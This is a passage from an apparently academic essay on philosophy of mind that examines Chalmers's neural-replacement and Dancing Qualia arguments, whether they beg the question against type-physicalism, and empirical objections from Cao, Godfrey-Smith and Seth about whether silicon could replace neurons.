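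Chalmers doesn't require the chip to have all of a neuron's powers. An opponent who points out that it lacks some of them is right, but still has to explain which of the missing powers matter to experience and why.

### How earlier authors set up the replacement

In a 1980 reply to Searle, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with chips, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaced. He thought Searle's view implied that the person would go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Chalmers later applied the same kind of case to the felt quality of experience rather than to meaning.

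Pylyshyn challenged Searle to name the right material, such as cells, proteins or atoms. He argued that something made of the wrong material could simulate the brain at whichever level Searle chose. If a finer detail, such as potassium concentration, affects how the system works, the simulation has to include its effect but need not contain the material that produces it. Pylyshyn did not argue that chips able to replace neurons could exist.

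Tom Cuda (1985) imagined replacing neurons with tiny people instead of chips. He was answering the objection that functionalism attributes conscious states to things that lack them, such as brain simulators built from water pipes. Surgeons remove one of a man's neurons and put in a homunculus who knows a great deal about neurophysiology and has a device for reading and changing the states of neurons. The homunculus also has a list of the missing neuron's connections, so he can read the cells that used to affect that neuron and adjust the cells that the neuron used to affect. Cuda explains how the replacement would work in more detail than Pylyshyn does, but he still has to assume that the homunculus knows enough and works fast enough.

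In *What Is a Mind?*, Arnold Zuboff stipulates the premise. A gadget of wires and transistors replaces a chunk of the brain and keeps "precisely the same causal relationship" with the rest. The person will therefore speak and behave as they would have without the replacement, since the parts of the brain that control speech and movement receive the same impulses. Zuboff then argues that it would be absurd for the person's experience to differ. In his view, a brain region contributes to experience only through its extrinsic role, meaning its effects on the rest of the mental system. Its intrinsic properties, such as its chemistry, matter only because they produce those effects.

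In one version, a surgeon secretly replaces only the left half of the visual cortex, which handles the right side of the visual field, with a gadget. The next day, the person treats the two sides of a page as looking alike. If the gadget changed the experience, the right side would look strange to the person, who could not say or even think so. Zuboff uses this case to answer those who believe that someone's colours could have been inverted since birth without anyone finding out. Such an inversion would have to include colour memories and associations. A change on one side would clash with those memories and with the other half of the visual field.

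Zuboff's stipulation guarantees only that the rest of the brain will carry on as before. The claim that the experience must therefore be the same is a separate premise, close to Chalmers's noticing premise, and needs its own defence. Zuboff also says his conclusion would hold even if the laws of nature ruled out any such gadget, because he thinks function determines experience as a matter of logic. Chalmers's principle, by contrast, supplies a counterexample to type-physicalism only if the laws of nature allow an isomorph of a human brain in another material.

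### Neurons that follow a recording

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) point out in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* that Pylyshyn's thought experiment removed the biological material and kept the causes and effects among the neurons, and that theirs does the reverse.

They imagine recording every action potential, the electrical pulse with which a neuron signals, in the brain of a participant who sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then imagine playing the recording back into the same neurons. A voltage clamp, which holds a cell at a chosen voltage, makes each neuron fire exactly when it did before and overrides any influence from the other neurons. The participant presses the button again, and the question is whether she also sees green.

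Suppose researchers record the firing of a woman's neurons while she sees green, then replay the recording in the same neurons. If she sees green again, and the firing is what causes her experience, then it shouldn't matter if the researchers block all the connections between neurons, cut out her visual cortex, or divide her brain until its neurons are scattered, since the recording keeps them firing. Anyone who thinks that scattered neurons could not produce an experience of green has to accept that something besides the firing matters.

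On Chalmers's definition, the replay changes the organisation before anyone blocks or cuts anything. In the original brain, one neuron's firing made another fire. In the replay, the clamp makes both fire, and the second would fire on time even if the first stayed silent. The participant is therefore not a functional isomorph of her earlier self, so the principle of organisational invariance does not imply that she sees green. It also doesn't imply that she sees nothing, because it makes the same organisation sufficient, but not necessary, for the same experience.

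The replay is more awkward for a type-physicalist who identifies seeing green with the firing of certain neurons, because the neurons are still there and still firing. On this view, the subject should see green even when the neurons are scattered. Adding calcium levels or glial activity to the neural kind would not help much, because the recording could in principle include them too, as Gidon and colleagues note. A better response is to define the neural kind partly by how neurons act on one another. A type-physicalist can do this without becoming a functionalist, as long as the kind still requires neurons. But this response concedes that the right cells firing in the right order are not enough for seeing green.

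A follow-up paper, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), describes a simulated network of five neurons. A green light made all five fire, while a red or blue light made only one fire. A device then replayed a recording of the network's response to green, monitoring each neuron and injecting current only if its voltage strayed from the recording. Under red light, the device supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. Under green light, the neurons followed the recording by themselves, so the device injected no current.

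In the green case, the neurons still made one another fire, but the network would no longer have responded differently to red, so its functional organisation had changed. The researchers conclude that a functionalist must accept the very odd claim that a device can alter or even abolish an experience while doing nothing to the brain.

This is a problem for a functionalist who identifies an experience with a functional organisation. Chalmers's principle is easier to reconcile with the result, since it allows that the experience might stay the same when the organisation changes. A functionalist could also say that the device only hides the neurons' dispositions, much as a glass is still fragile when it is packed too well to break. The researchers deny that the device is merely external to the computation, because it prevents the network from reaching some of its possible states. The disagreement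 is partly about causation. Their claim that cause and effect are intact concerns the mechanism that actually operates, while their claim that the organisation has changed concerns what would have happened with a different input. Chalmers's definition covers both, and so does his switch, since the silicon circuit has to respond correctly to every input the neurons might have received.

### Neurons simulated on one computer

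A computer could realise the two-component table by storing "on" or "off" for A and B in two places in its memory. At each tick, its processor would read both entries, find the matching row and write the new states. If someone changed the entry for B, the entry for A would update at the next tick as the table specifies, so the dependencies would hold for every combination of states. But no wire would run from B to A. All the influence would pass through one processor, as it would if the computer simulated a whole brain.

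Chalmers imagines homunculi replacing the neurons in a brain, then gradually taking over one another's tasks until a single homunculus performs them all and keeps a written record of each component's state. He thinks this system will have the same experiences as the original brain if it keeps the same causal organisation, even among marks on paper. The homunculus need not share those experiences, since it only helps the causal process along.

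Supporters of integrated information theory disagree. They hold that experience depends on a system's cause-effect structure, the ways its physical parts constrain one another. Φ (phi) measures how much information the system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the theory is about what a physical system can do to itself, not about an abstract computation, so simulating a brain on an ordinary serial computer would not reproduce the brain's cause-effect structure.

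Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch observe in *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the machine. They argue that to find out whether a computer is conscious, we should examine its physical components, such as transistors, rather than the neurons it simulates. Each transistor interacts directly with only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems with low Φ, even if it simulated every synapse of a human brain. They have not done the calculation to check this.

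*What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends integrated information theory, accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if it met the theory's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to ours. Chalmers's separate chips might therefore qualify, although a shared computer would not. This is uncertain because each chip performs its own digital computation. Under the theory, the scale that counts is the one at which Φ is highest, and that might be the scale of the transistors inside the chips. So someone can deny that a simulated brain has our experiences without being a type-physicalist about neurons.

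In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan uses gradual replacement to challenge this view. He imagines tiny robots that transfer the work of Tononi's neurons to an external computer one at a time, along with the connections between neurons already transferred. He assumes that Tononi's behaviour stays the same throughout. According to the theory, Φ falls and consciousness fades. But the resulting "Twin Tononi" still insists that he is conscious. Until someone shows him a scan of his head, he also insists that no simulated brain could be conscious.

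Shanahan's main point is that Φ plays no causal role in what Tononi or his twin says about being conscious. Tononi doesn't calculate his own Φ before saying he is conscious, and the twin says the same thing through a matching chain of causes. A defender of the theory can reply that Tononi is right and the twin is wrong, even though neither could tell from what he says or thinks whether he is the one who is right. This reply is consistent, but it fits badly with Tononi and Koch's starting point that consciousness is the one thing they are certain of.

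Chalmers could avoid this dispute by requiring the components of an isomorph to act on each other directly, which would exclude neurons simulated on a shared processor. But his switch could also connect a simulated circuit to the brain. If the circuit sent the right signals, the subject would make no new judgement, and anyone who thought the simulation changed the experience would still have to explain why the subject failed to notice.

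## Whether the replacement premise begs the question

A type-physicalist may object to Chalmers's argument at the step before the switch, where he replaces neurons with silicon without changing the brain's functional organisation. If an experience is a neural state, removing the neurons removes something that matters to experience. Assuming that everything relevant survives the replacement would therefore mean assuming that type-physicalism is false.

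The replacement premise is only that a chip can take over a neuron's causal role, which people who deny Chalmers's conclusion can accept. Searle, for example, imagined a patient whose voice calmly describes a red object while his experience shrinks, so he allowed that silicon could preserve behaviour without preserving experience. The premise and the conclusion are therefore different claims. The premise would beg the question if it meant that a chip can take over everything a neuron contributes to experience, because Chalmers would then have nothing left to prove. He may still not be entitled to the premise, depending on what he uses it to prove.

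### When an argument begs the question

An argument begs the question if it rests on a premise that people who doubt the conclusion have no independent reason to accept. A reason is independent if it doesn't already rely on the conclusion. Suppose a juror doubts that a witness is honest, and a lawyer replies that the witness has promised to tell the truth. The promise is credible only if the witness is honest, so it gives the juror no reason to stop doubting.

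Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, thinks that one argument for alien consciousness begs the question. The argument is that aliens who build cities and fly spaceships must be conscious because consciousness best explains such sophisticated behaviour. But someone who suspects that only carbon-based creatures are conscious doubts that explanation. Schwitzgebel thinks we could answer this person only with a well-supported general account of how conscious processing differs from unconscious processing, which nobody has.

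An argument does not beg the question merely because an opponent rejects one of its premises. Anyone who rejects a valid argument's conclusion has to reject at least one premise, so by that standard every valid argument would beg the question against the people it was meant to persuade. Whether someone begs the question also depends on their support for the premise. One person can beg the question by relying on a premise without evidence, while another who has evidence for the same premise does not.

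In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel says that Chalmers needs to persuade people who suspect that biochemistry may be essential to consciousness, so that a silicon isomorph would only seem to be conscious. An argument aimed at them has to start from premises that are neutral about whether the isomorph is conscious. A committed type-physicalist is harder to persuade than someone with a suspicion, but for both, the test is whether they could accept the replacement premise for reasons independent of the conclusion.

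Chalmers points out that a stronger version of his argument, which concluded that the link between organisation and experience is logically necessary and not just a law of nature, would be circular. His arguments start from the empirical fact that he, or some other biological system, has experiences. To reach the stronger conclusion, he would have to show that it is logically necessary for a brain with this organisation to have experiences. He thinks the best way to do so would be to assume analytic functionalism, on which the concept of an experience is the concept of a causal role. But that is the kind of functionalism the stronger argument was meant to establish.

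For the weaker conclusion, Chalmers compares his thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat, which seems to be both alive and dead on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. The cat doesn't prove any interpretation correct, but every interpretation has to account for it, just as every theory of consciousness has to account for the switch. This is a modest use of a thought experiment, because opponents may reject any premise as long as they accept the consequences.

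### A conclusion about isomorphs and a conclusion about silicon

Chalmers's argument might support either of two conclusions. The conditional conclusion, known as the principle of organisational invariance, is that if a functional isomorph of a conscious system exists, it has the same experiences. The existence conclusion is that a silicon system could have experiences like ours. To get from the first to the second, we have to add that the laws of nature allow a silicon isomorph of a human brain.

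The difference is easy to miss because a conditional can be true even when nothing meets its condition. "Any passenger who misses the last train has to walk home" may be true on a night when everyone catches it. Mogensen notes that the principle is likewise consistent with a hypothesis he associates with Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, that no isomorph of a conscious brain could exist without neurons, glia and the like. He criticises Chalmers's case for the conditional and takes no position on whether inorganic isomorphs are possible. Schwitzgebel separates the same two steps and thinks both have problems.

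If the hypothesis is true, the principle does not apply to silicon, though it still applies to brains made of neurons. Suppose one brain contained slightly more of a heavy carbon isotope than another, and this made no difference to what any neuron did. The principle implies that the two brains would have the same experiences when in corresponding states. Most type-physicalists would agree, since few would define a neural kind by its isotopes. The principle would then be true but would pose little challenge to type-physicalism.

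The conditional alone gives Chalmers no counterexample to type-physicalism. A type-physicalist can accept the whole Dancing Qualia argument, deny that silicon isomorphs are possible, and still identify pain with a neural state. Chalmers concludes that systems that duplicate our organisation will be conscious even if they are made of silicon or water pipes, and he thinks this gives some support to the ambitions of artificial intelligence. But this conclusion is still a conditional, so it supports those ambitions only if someone could build such a system.

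Schwitzgebel prefers a different argument that silicon could be conscious, one that needs no isomorphs. He argues that if the universe contains many species that behave in ways as sophisticated as ours, it would be suspiciously lucky for humans to be the only conscious ones, just as it would be for us to live at its exact centre. Even if this argument succeeded, it would not refute type-physicalism, because the other species might have kinds of experience that no human has, each identical with its own physical kind. Chalmers needs an isomorph because he wants to show that the same experience can occur in a different material.

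The charge that Chalmers begs the question could be about whether silicon isomorphs exist, whether their parts could be swapped for neurons, or whether what a description of the organisation leaves out is relevant. These three versions need different answers. The division is this report's reconstruction, not a published classification.

### Assuming that silicon isomorphs are possible

Chalmers treats his silicon isomorph as possible, and a critic may ask what justifies this. In the argument for the principle, its possibility follows from the claim he wants to refute, that the laws of nature allow two isomorphs with different experiences. Anyone who denies the principle makes this claim, and so already accepts that both isomorphs are possible. Chalmers therefore doesn't beg the question by supposing that they are, just as a mathematician doesn't beg the question when she proves that there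 is no largest whole number by supposing that there is one and then adding 1 to it.

Isomorphs were also part of the debate before Chalmers. Block and Searle described crowds and water pipes with the organisation of a brain as examples of organisation without experience. Chalmers cites Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan for the argument that two isomorphs might see different colours. But some arguments of this sort concern only what is logically possible. A critic can consistently say that a silicon isomorph is conceivable but that the laws of nature rule it out. That critic does not dispute the principle and does not hold the supposition at the start of the argument.

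The supposition also doesn't specify what the isomorphs are made of. Chalmers chooses silicon "without loss of generality", because if the only isomorphs with different experiences were made of another material, he could run the argument with that material. He says that the argument extends to isomorphs of any shape, size and physical makeup, since all it needs is a series of intermediate cases with the same organisation. The choice of silicon is therefore harmless, but the need for such a series is a substantial condition.

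Some critics object that no silicon part could do even a neuron's local job, perhaps because no program could compute a neuron's outputs from its inputs. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, and he replies that if they were right, silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle.

This is a good defence of the conditional conclusion, but it gives up the existence conclusion. Chalmers might propose a different material, since uncomputability would rule out a digital chip but perhaps not every device without neurons. He would then need evidence that the new material could perform the neurons' function.

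He offers only a little evidence that silicon could replace neurons. He wrote in 1995 that we already had prosthetic arms and legs, that prosthetic eyes were in the foreseeable future, and that there seemed to be no reason why a prosthetic neuron should be impossible in principle. The comparison with limbs is weak, because an artificial leg can bear a person's weight without matching the organisation of a real leg in any detail, whereas an isomorph of a brain has to match the brain closely enough to preserve everything the person is disposed to do.

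In the case against type-physicalism, the premise that silicon isomorphs exist needs more evidence, but it doesn't beg the question. Without deciding whether silicon feels anything, physiologists and engineers can investigate whether a silicon device can respond as a neuron does. Someone who doubts Chalmers's conclusion could therefore accept their findings.

### Assuming that the parts are interchangeable

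Two isomorphs can exist even if neither could use the other's parts. Suppose two offices process orders in the same way, one in English and the other in Mandarin. Each clerk has a counterpart in the other office who follows the same rules. If a clerk and her counterpart change places, neither can read the forms that arrive at her new desk. An interpreter at each desk would solve the problem, unless the interpreting made the orders late.

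Chalmers's transducers act as interpreters between neurons and silicon chips. He supposes a person and a silicon isomorph, but that doesn't guarantee that transducers can connect the parts of one to the parts of the other. The replacement premise adds that they can. Mogensen draws the same distinction when he says that we might grant the possibility of a silicon isomorph and still doubt that we could replace single neurons while keeping the organisation intact. For example, an isomorph might run too fast or too slowly for its parts to work in a human brain. Adjusting the speed could fix that, but not every mismatch.

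Replacing one neuron might also be much easier than replacing many, so success with one would not show that many could be replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies illustrates the fallacy of composition with a team of excellent researchers, who may still make a poor team if they can't work together. Chips that work individually could also fail together. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each chip and its transducers used a millionth of a watt. One would do no harm, but ten billion of them, replacing roughly a tenth of the brain's neurons, would use 10,000 watts, and the heat would destroy the remaining tissue.

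Chalmers considers a practical obstacle of this kind, that the skull might not have enough room for the silicon to do its work. He replies that replacement might be technologically impossible but still possible under the laws of nature, and that a merely technical fact has no clear bearing on the principle. This seems right about lack of room, because the chips could stay outside the head and communicate with the body by radio, as he elsewhere says homunculi replacing neurons could do. A radio signal travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, roughly as long as a nerve impulse lasts, so the distance need not cause a significant delay.

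But a technical obstacle may come from the laws of nature. If those laws made every possible silicon substitute for a neuron produce too much heat or respond too late, better engineering wouldn't help. Chalmers's reply covers only obstacles that more advanced technology could remove, so he needs a different answer for the others.

Chalmers says that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some systems. Critics must then say whether the invariance principle holds only for those systems. If they say it does, Chalmers finds their position arbitrary. If they say it doesn't, their objection must rest on something deeper than the feasibility of replacement.

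The charge of arbitrariness is convincing when the obstacle to replacement has no plausible connection with experience. Suppose that two silicon isomorphs differ only in their connectors, and that only one has connectors that fit human tissue. It would be strange if the shape of a connector determined whether a system saw red. But suppose instead that silicon can't work among neurons because neurons rely on a chemistry that silicon lacks. A type-physicalist may think that the same chemistry is part of what an experience is. The chemistry would then explain both why replacement fails and why the experiences differ, so the connection between the two wouldn't be arbitrary.

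Chalmers also needs a series of replacements that leads from a conscious brain to a system without the relevant neural kind. A technician can exchange the chips of two similar computers one at a time, and a surgeon might one day exchange neurons for other neurons, but neither series does this. If the rest of his argument worked, one such series would be enough for his case against type-physicalism, because a single counterexample would refute the identity theory. His appeal to arbitrariness can't make up for the lack of such a series, and he wouldn't need the appeal if he had one.

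Against type-physicalists who identify colour experience with activity in one small visual area, Chalmers still has to assume that silicon could replace that one circuit, but this is far easier to believe than that it could replace every neuron in the brain.

Even that small exchange might cause problems if the brain is indeterministic. Aides points out in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that a neural circuit and its silicon counterpart might then receive the same inputs and still drift into different states. He compares this to a program that produces a slightly different video each time it runs. Either video might look fine by itself, but one that alternated between frames from the two might look wrong. Flipping the switch back and forth could similarly send the rest of the brain a sequence of signals that neither circuit would have produced alone, and the subject might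 notice.

Chalmers could answer by having the surgeons copy the exact state of the neurons into the silicon circuit just before each flip, and the state of the silicon into the neurons before flipping back. He could then claim only that every outcome has the same probability as before, not that everything goes on exactly as it would have without the flip, because in an indeterministic brain there may be no single way it would have gone. A second experiment, with a switch between two circuits of neurons, would also help. If their states diverged, flipping that switch might cause the same disturbance with no change of material. The subject would then be noticing mismatched signals, not a change from red to blue.

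Schwitzgebel raises, but sets aside, the smaller complaint that a person with a backup circuit and a switch isn't strictly isomorphic to the same person without them. If consciousness depends on the whole system, the extra parts might change the experience. Chalmers treats a disconnected circuit as irrelevant because it doesn't affect the rest of the brain. Some type-physicalists would have no reason to agree. If the disconnected neurons still receive their inputs, they keep firing as before, and someone who identifies seeing red with that firing could say the red experience is still there.

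It would beg the question to dismiss this possibility on the ground that only a part's effects can matter to experience. But Chalmers can avoid the issue by having the flip destroy the neurons. He could even do without the switch if surgeons replaced the neurons with silicon in a single quick operation. There would then be no spare circuit before or after the operation. The colours would no longer dance back and forth, but the subject's experience would still change without the subject noticing.

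### Assuming that the omitted details are irrelevant

Whether silicon can match a brain depends on how finely we describe the brain. A coarse description fits many materials, but it omits much of the brain's chemistry, and Chalmers seems to assume that this chemistry is irrelevant to experience. If we add detail to avoid the assumption, fewer materials fit, and at the finest grain only neurons do. A critic can therefore object that Chalmers gets his silicon isomorphs only by leaving out the features that type-physicalists care about.

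Chalmers does not answer the complaint in this form, but the order of his argument suggests a reply he could give. He begins by supposing that two isomorphs have different experiences. They share everything included in the description of their organisation, so the difference must come from something the description omits. At this stage, he has therefore granted that the omitted details matter to experience, rather than assuming that they don't.

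He doesn't conclude that they are irrelevant until later, with the help of the noticing premise. A type-physicalist who rejects the noticing premise can accept the coarse description and the exchange of parts and still believe that experience depends on a chemical process that never affects when a neuron fires. The replacement premise is compatible with that belief, so it can't beg the question against it.

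Defining isomorphs at the finest grain doesn't help either side much. If isomorphs had to match in every physical detail, the principle would imply only that physically identical systems have the same experiences, which type-physicalists already accept. A critic who insists on this grain removes the conflict with type-physicalism but doesn't show that the principle is false at a coarser grain.

Chalmers uses a coarser grain because he wants to show that nothing the subject is disposed to say or do changes when the switch flips. He can therefore leave out details that don't affect these dispositions, without assuming anything about whether those details affect experience. Mogensen points out that the replacements could be smaller than whole neurons, or perhaps larger, as long as the system keeps the same behavioural capacities.

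The subject's judgements are less straightforward than their speech. If judgements could depend on details below the chosen grain, the person with the silicon circuit might form a new judgement while saying the same things. Some critics object that Chalmers assumes a functional account of judgement to rule this out.

Chalmers's support for the noticing premise faces a similar charge. In the Fading Qualia argument, he says that Joe, whose experience has faded, is rational and has no functional pathology, because Joe is a functional isomorph of the original person and so his processes work as well. According to Mogensen, Ned Block objected in 2023 that Joe does have a pathology on a natural reading of the term, since the processes by which he judges his own experience are misfiring completely. Block added that it begs the question to define pathology so that two isomorphs can never differ in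 it. Mogensen finds the objection understandable and thinks the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. But he also finds Joe's case so bizarre that he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

Block's objection seems correct. Someone who thinks that experience depends on neurons can say that introspection is healthy only when its judgements match the experience, and that in Joe they don't. Arguing that Joe must be healthy because he is organised like a healthy person assumes that organisation settles whether introspection works, and someone who doubts the principle has no independent reason to grant that. After the flip, the person with the switch is in the same position as Joe. But Chalmers also supports the noticing premise on the grounds that rational, attentive people generally judge their experiences correctly. A type-physicalist can accept this about people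 with ordinary brains and ask why it should still hold for someone whose visual cortex is partly silicon.

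## The reply that no silicon part could do what a neuron does

Some philosophers and neuroscientists reject Chalmers's replacement premise on empirical grounds, before he reaches the switch. They think that a neuron does far more than pass on electrical pulses, that much of this work depends on its chemistry, and that a silicon chip therefore couldn't take its place. They don't need a view on what a perfect silicon copy of a neuron would contribute to experience, because they doubt that anyone could make one.

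### Why a function limits what can perform it

Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, reconsiders Putnam's 1967 view that creatures with different physical make-ups share some psychological states, which he thought "overwhelmingly probable". Cao thinks this is much less likely than it seemed, because a function limits what can perform it.

Some functions limit the choice of material more than others. Almost anything heavy can hold a door open, but a replacement heart valve has to open and close about 100,000 times a day for years without tearing or making the blood clot, and only a few materials can do that. Each added requirement rules out more candidates. Cao argues that the usual examples of multiple realisability have clean, single-purpose functions, while a brain has many functions that depend on one another.

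She illustrates the point with colour. The brain's greyish pink colour has no function. But an object gets its colour from its materials, and there is probably no set of materials that looks green and also does everything the brain's materials do. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate of the brain.

Engineers usually keep functions separate so that they can change one part without disturbing the others, but systems produced by selection need not be organized this way. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who used an artificial form of selection to configure chips with rearrangeable circuits. Some of the successful configurations depended on where their components were relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on room temperature, which Thompson tried to correct by evolving them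 in fridges set to different temperatures. Copying only the circuit diagram of such a chip would leave out something it needed to work.

Cao thinks evolution has produced dependencies like this throughout the brain. She borrows William Wimsatt's term "generative entrenchment" for the way later features come to rely on earlier ones, including some that began as accidents. After enough time, a change to an early feature disrupts everything that relies on it.

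### What a chip would have to copy

On a simple picture of the brain, a neuron adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes a related assumption, the Neuron Doctrine, that neurons' firing is the only brain activity needed to explain thought and consciousness. If the doctrine were true, a chip replacing a neuron would only have to fire at the right times. Cao gives examples of other things it might have to do.

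One of them is nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons produce when they are active. Most chemical signals pass from one neuron to another across a narrow gap called a synapse. Nitric oxide passes through cell membranes, so it spreads in all directions and can make nearby neurons more or less excitable whether or not they have a synapse with the neuron that produced it.

If a cubic millimetre of cortex contains 50,000 neurons and a billion synapses, and the gas acts within a tenth of a millimetre of its source, about 200 neurons and 4 million synapses are within its range. A chip replacing the source would have to release the gas at the right moments, and a chip replacing a neighbour would have to measure the gas wherever the original neuron responded to it. Seth considers this infeasible in so many places, and he adds that dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas.

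If every cell in the area were a chip, none would need to release gas, because the chips could send each other numbers representing its concentration. But some device would still have to calculate the concentration at every relevant place, accounting for every recent simulated release, as fast as the gas would spread.

ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, raises a different problem. A neuron uses it to pump ions back across its membrane after firing, but neurons and astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, also release it as a signal. Zhang and colleagues (2003), whom Cao cites, found that activity at some synapses leads astrocytes to release ATP, which then suppresses transmission at other synapses. A chip runs on electric current, so it would not need ATP for energy. But among living cells, it would still have to release ATP at the same times and in the same amounts as the cell it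 replaced.

Using some other molecule to carry the signal may be no easier, because that molecule may already have a different role. For example, neurons respond to adenosine but also have receptors for guanosine, a similar molecule with some of the same effects and some different ones. Replacing adenosine with guanosine would therefore disturb other processes. Dopamine is at least as hard to replace, since it has roles in learning from rewards, the control of thought and the brain's blood flow.

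Metabolism can also affect the spikes themselves. Seth cites Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), who argue that neurons fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from reactive oxygen species, by-products of metabolism that damage cells. A chip doesn't produce these by-products, but the neuron's neighbours receive the protective spikes along with all the others. To send them the same signals, the chip would have to keep track of when the neuron would have needed protection, and fire then.

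Neurons also change as a result of what they do. Cao counts these changes as part of a neuron's output because they affect how it will respond later. A chip that matched a neuron perfectly one day might therefore fail to match it the next. She considers the objection that such changes matter for learning but not for what someone perceives at a given instant. She accepts that we might be able to ignore them over a few hundred milliseconds, but thinks they may help the brain adapt to its inputs and stay stable even over such short periods.

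It isn't obvious that surgeons should replace whole neurons. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, can produce local spikes that release neurotransmitter nearby but rarely affect the cell body. A chip that copied only the signals leaving the cell body would miss these local spikes. Glia also matter, since astrocytes in fruit flies directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Han and colleagues (2013), also cited by Cao, found that adult mice learned better after receiving grafts of human glial cells. Chalmers already allows for glia, so they add to the surgeons' work but don't by themselves show that it is impossible.

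We could also add nitric oxide, ATP and the protective spikes to the description of the brain's organisation, as with potassium in the two-cell example. Cao argues that a replacement would have to reproduce all of them together, in the available space and at the right speed. She points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation. A computer may be able to simulate any such process in theory, but if the simulation is enough orders of magnitude slower than the original, the laws of nature may rule out running it inside a working brain.

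This makes it plausible that nobody could replace a whole brain with digital chips. It is less clear how much it threatens the easiest version of Chalmers's argument, which replaces only a small visual circuit. Cao says her doubts apply mainly to everything a brain does in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer functional properties matter there. But the circuit in Chalmers's argument has to work in ordinary conditions, surrounded by living cells that depend on receiving nitric oxide and ATP, so a device's success at recognising shapes in a laboratory would not show that it could replace the circuit.

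### Timing and brain waves

Objections that Cao raised in a course Peter Godfrey-Smith was teaching were part of what led Godfrey-Smith to doubt the replacement premise. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that it doesn't make sense to speak of a perfect functional duplicate in another material. Two systems can do things that are more or less alike. But if a process takes a millisecond longer in one of them, or two parallel processes are slightly less well synchronised, the systems differ functionally, though perhaps only slightly. He thinks there is no good answer to how exactly the timing has to match before the duplicate counts as perfect.

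As surgeons replace one neuron after another, he expects these small differences to accumulate and change the person's behaviour, if only in its timing and in how precisely the person repeats a movement. Since the system is no longer doing the same thing, he sees no reason to think the experience must stay the same. In earlier work, which Seth summarises, Godfrey-Smith traced such differences to the metabolism of living cells, their electromagnetic fields and the fine details of their timing.

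Godfrey-Smith conjectures that felt experience depends on the combination of activity across large parts of the brain and the signals that neurons send one another through synapses. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the large-scale activity as slow and fast waves, which come largely from movements of ions that are too weak to make a neuron fire. His evidence includes experiments on fruit flies by Bruno van Swinderen and his colleagues. In one of them, each fly saw a large object and a small one flickering at different rates, and the experimenters could tell which object had its attention from the flicker in its brain activity. Flies usually prefer large objects. When the experimenters activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make the small object more attractive, the fly attended to it more, and faster waves in its brain, at about 20 to 30 cycles per second, synchronized with the small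 object's flicker.

These experiments connect brain waves with attention, but they don't show that flies feel anything or, if they do, that the waves are responsible. Godfrey-Smith gives another reason to link the waves with experience. We experience each moment as a whole, in which the thing we attend to stands out against bodily sensations, mood and level of energy. He thinks a large-scale pattern that all the senses can disturb would explain this naturally. He also reports Block's question of why flickering electric lights don't obviously affect our experience if brain waves matter so much to it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

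Godfrey-Smith's argument about accumulating differences is an objection to the replacement premise. If the waves affect when neurons fire, a chip that sends the right pulses but contributes nothing to the waves will change what its neighbours do. But he also says that an artificial system would need to physically have patterns like these, not just model them. Someone who accepted that requirement might have doubts about a simulated circuit even if its outputs were perfect.

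### Brains without a line between hardware and software

Seth calls his position biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His criticism of neural replacement does not require that view. He argues that it is difficult, and may be impossible, to separate what a brain does from what it is.

A programmer can ignore the physics of the transistors because engineers have designed the machine so that the physics doesn't affect what the program does. Seth calls this a separation of scales, and the idea of causal closure makes it more precise. A high-level description is causally closed if interventions at that level settle what happens next at that level, as far as anything does, and finer details add nothing. Suppose we describe a brain only by which neurons fire and when. If this description is closed, changing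 the chemistry while keeping the present firing fixed will never alter later firing. If it isn't closed, a chip that tracks only firing will eventually go wrong. Researchers have begun to develop measures of closure, and Seth suggests using them to find how much detail we can leave out of a description of the brain. He expects closure to be partly or wholly absent in biological systems, but nobody has settled this for human brains.

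He also denies that we may simply imagine a silicon brain that replicates everything relevant. If there are good reasons to think that the laws of nature exclude such a brain, he says, imagining it tells us little about our world. This is a fair response to someone who wants to show that silicon could be conscious, but Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is conditional. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical essay on the article, objects that Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's points count against the claim that consciousness can occur in other materials, but not against the principle. Seth says that they also apply to the Dancing Qualia argument. Both can be right, since the critics may rule out the series of replacements the argument uses without showing that its conclusion is false.

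Commentators on Seth's article have objected more strongly to the claim that consciousness requires life. According to the same essay, Leonard Dung reconstructs the reasoning as follows: only living systems can have a certain feature, consciousness requires that feature, and so only living systems can be conscious. Dung finds no good reason in the article to think that consciousness requires any of the features Seth discusses. Matthias Michel adds that many of these biological processes work just as well without consciousness. We digest food, fight infections and regulate our temperature during dreamless sleep.

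Readers sympathetic to Seth may still disagree with him about which biological processes matter. Seth favours a framework on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce surprise. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks this framework is probably a mistake. Reducing surprise can conflict with reproducing, since a male funnel-web spider that never left his den would meet few surprises but would never mate.

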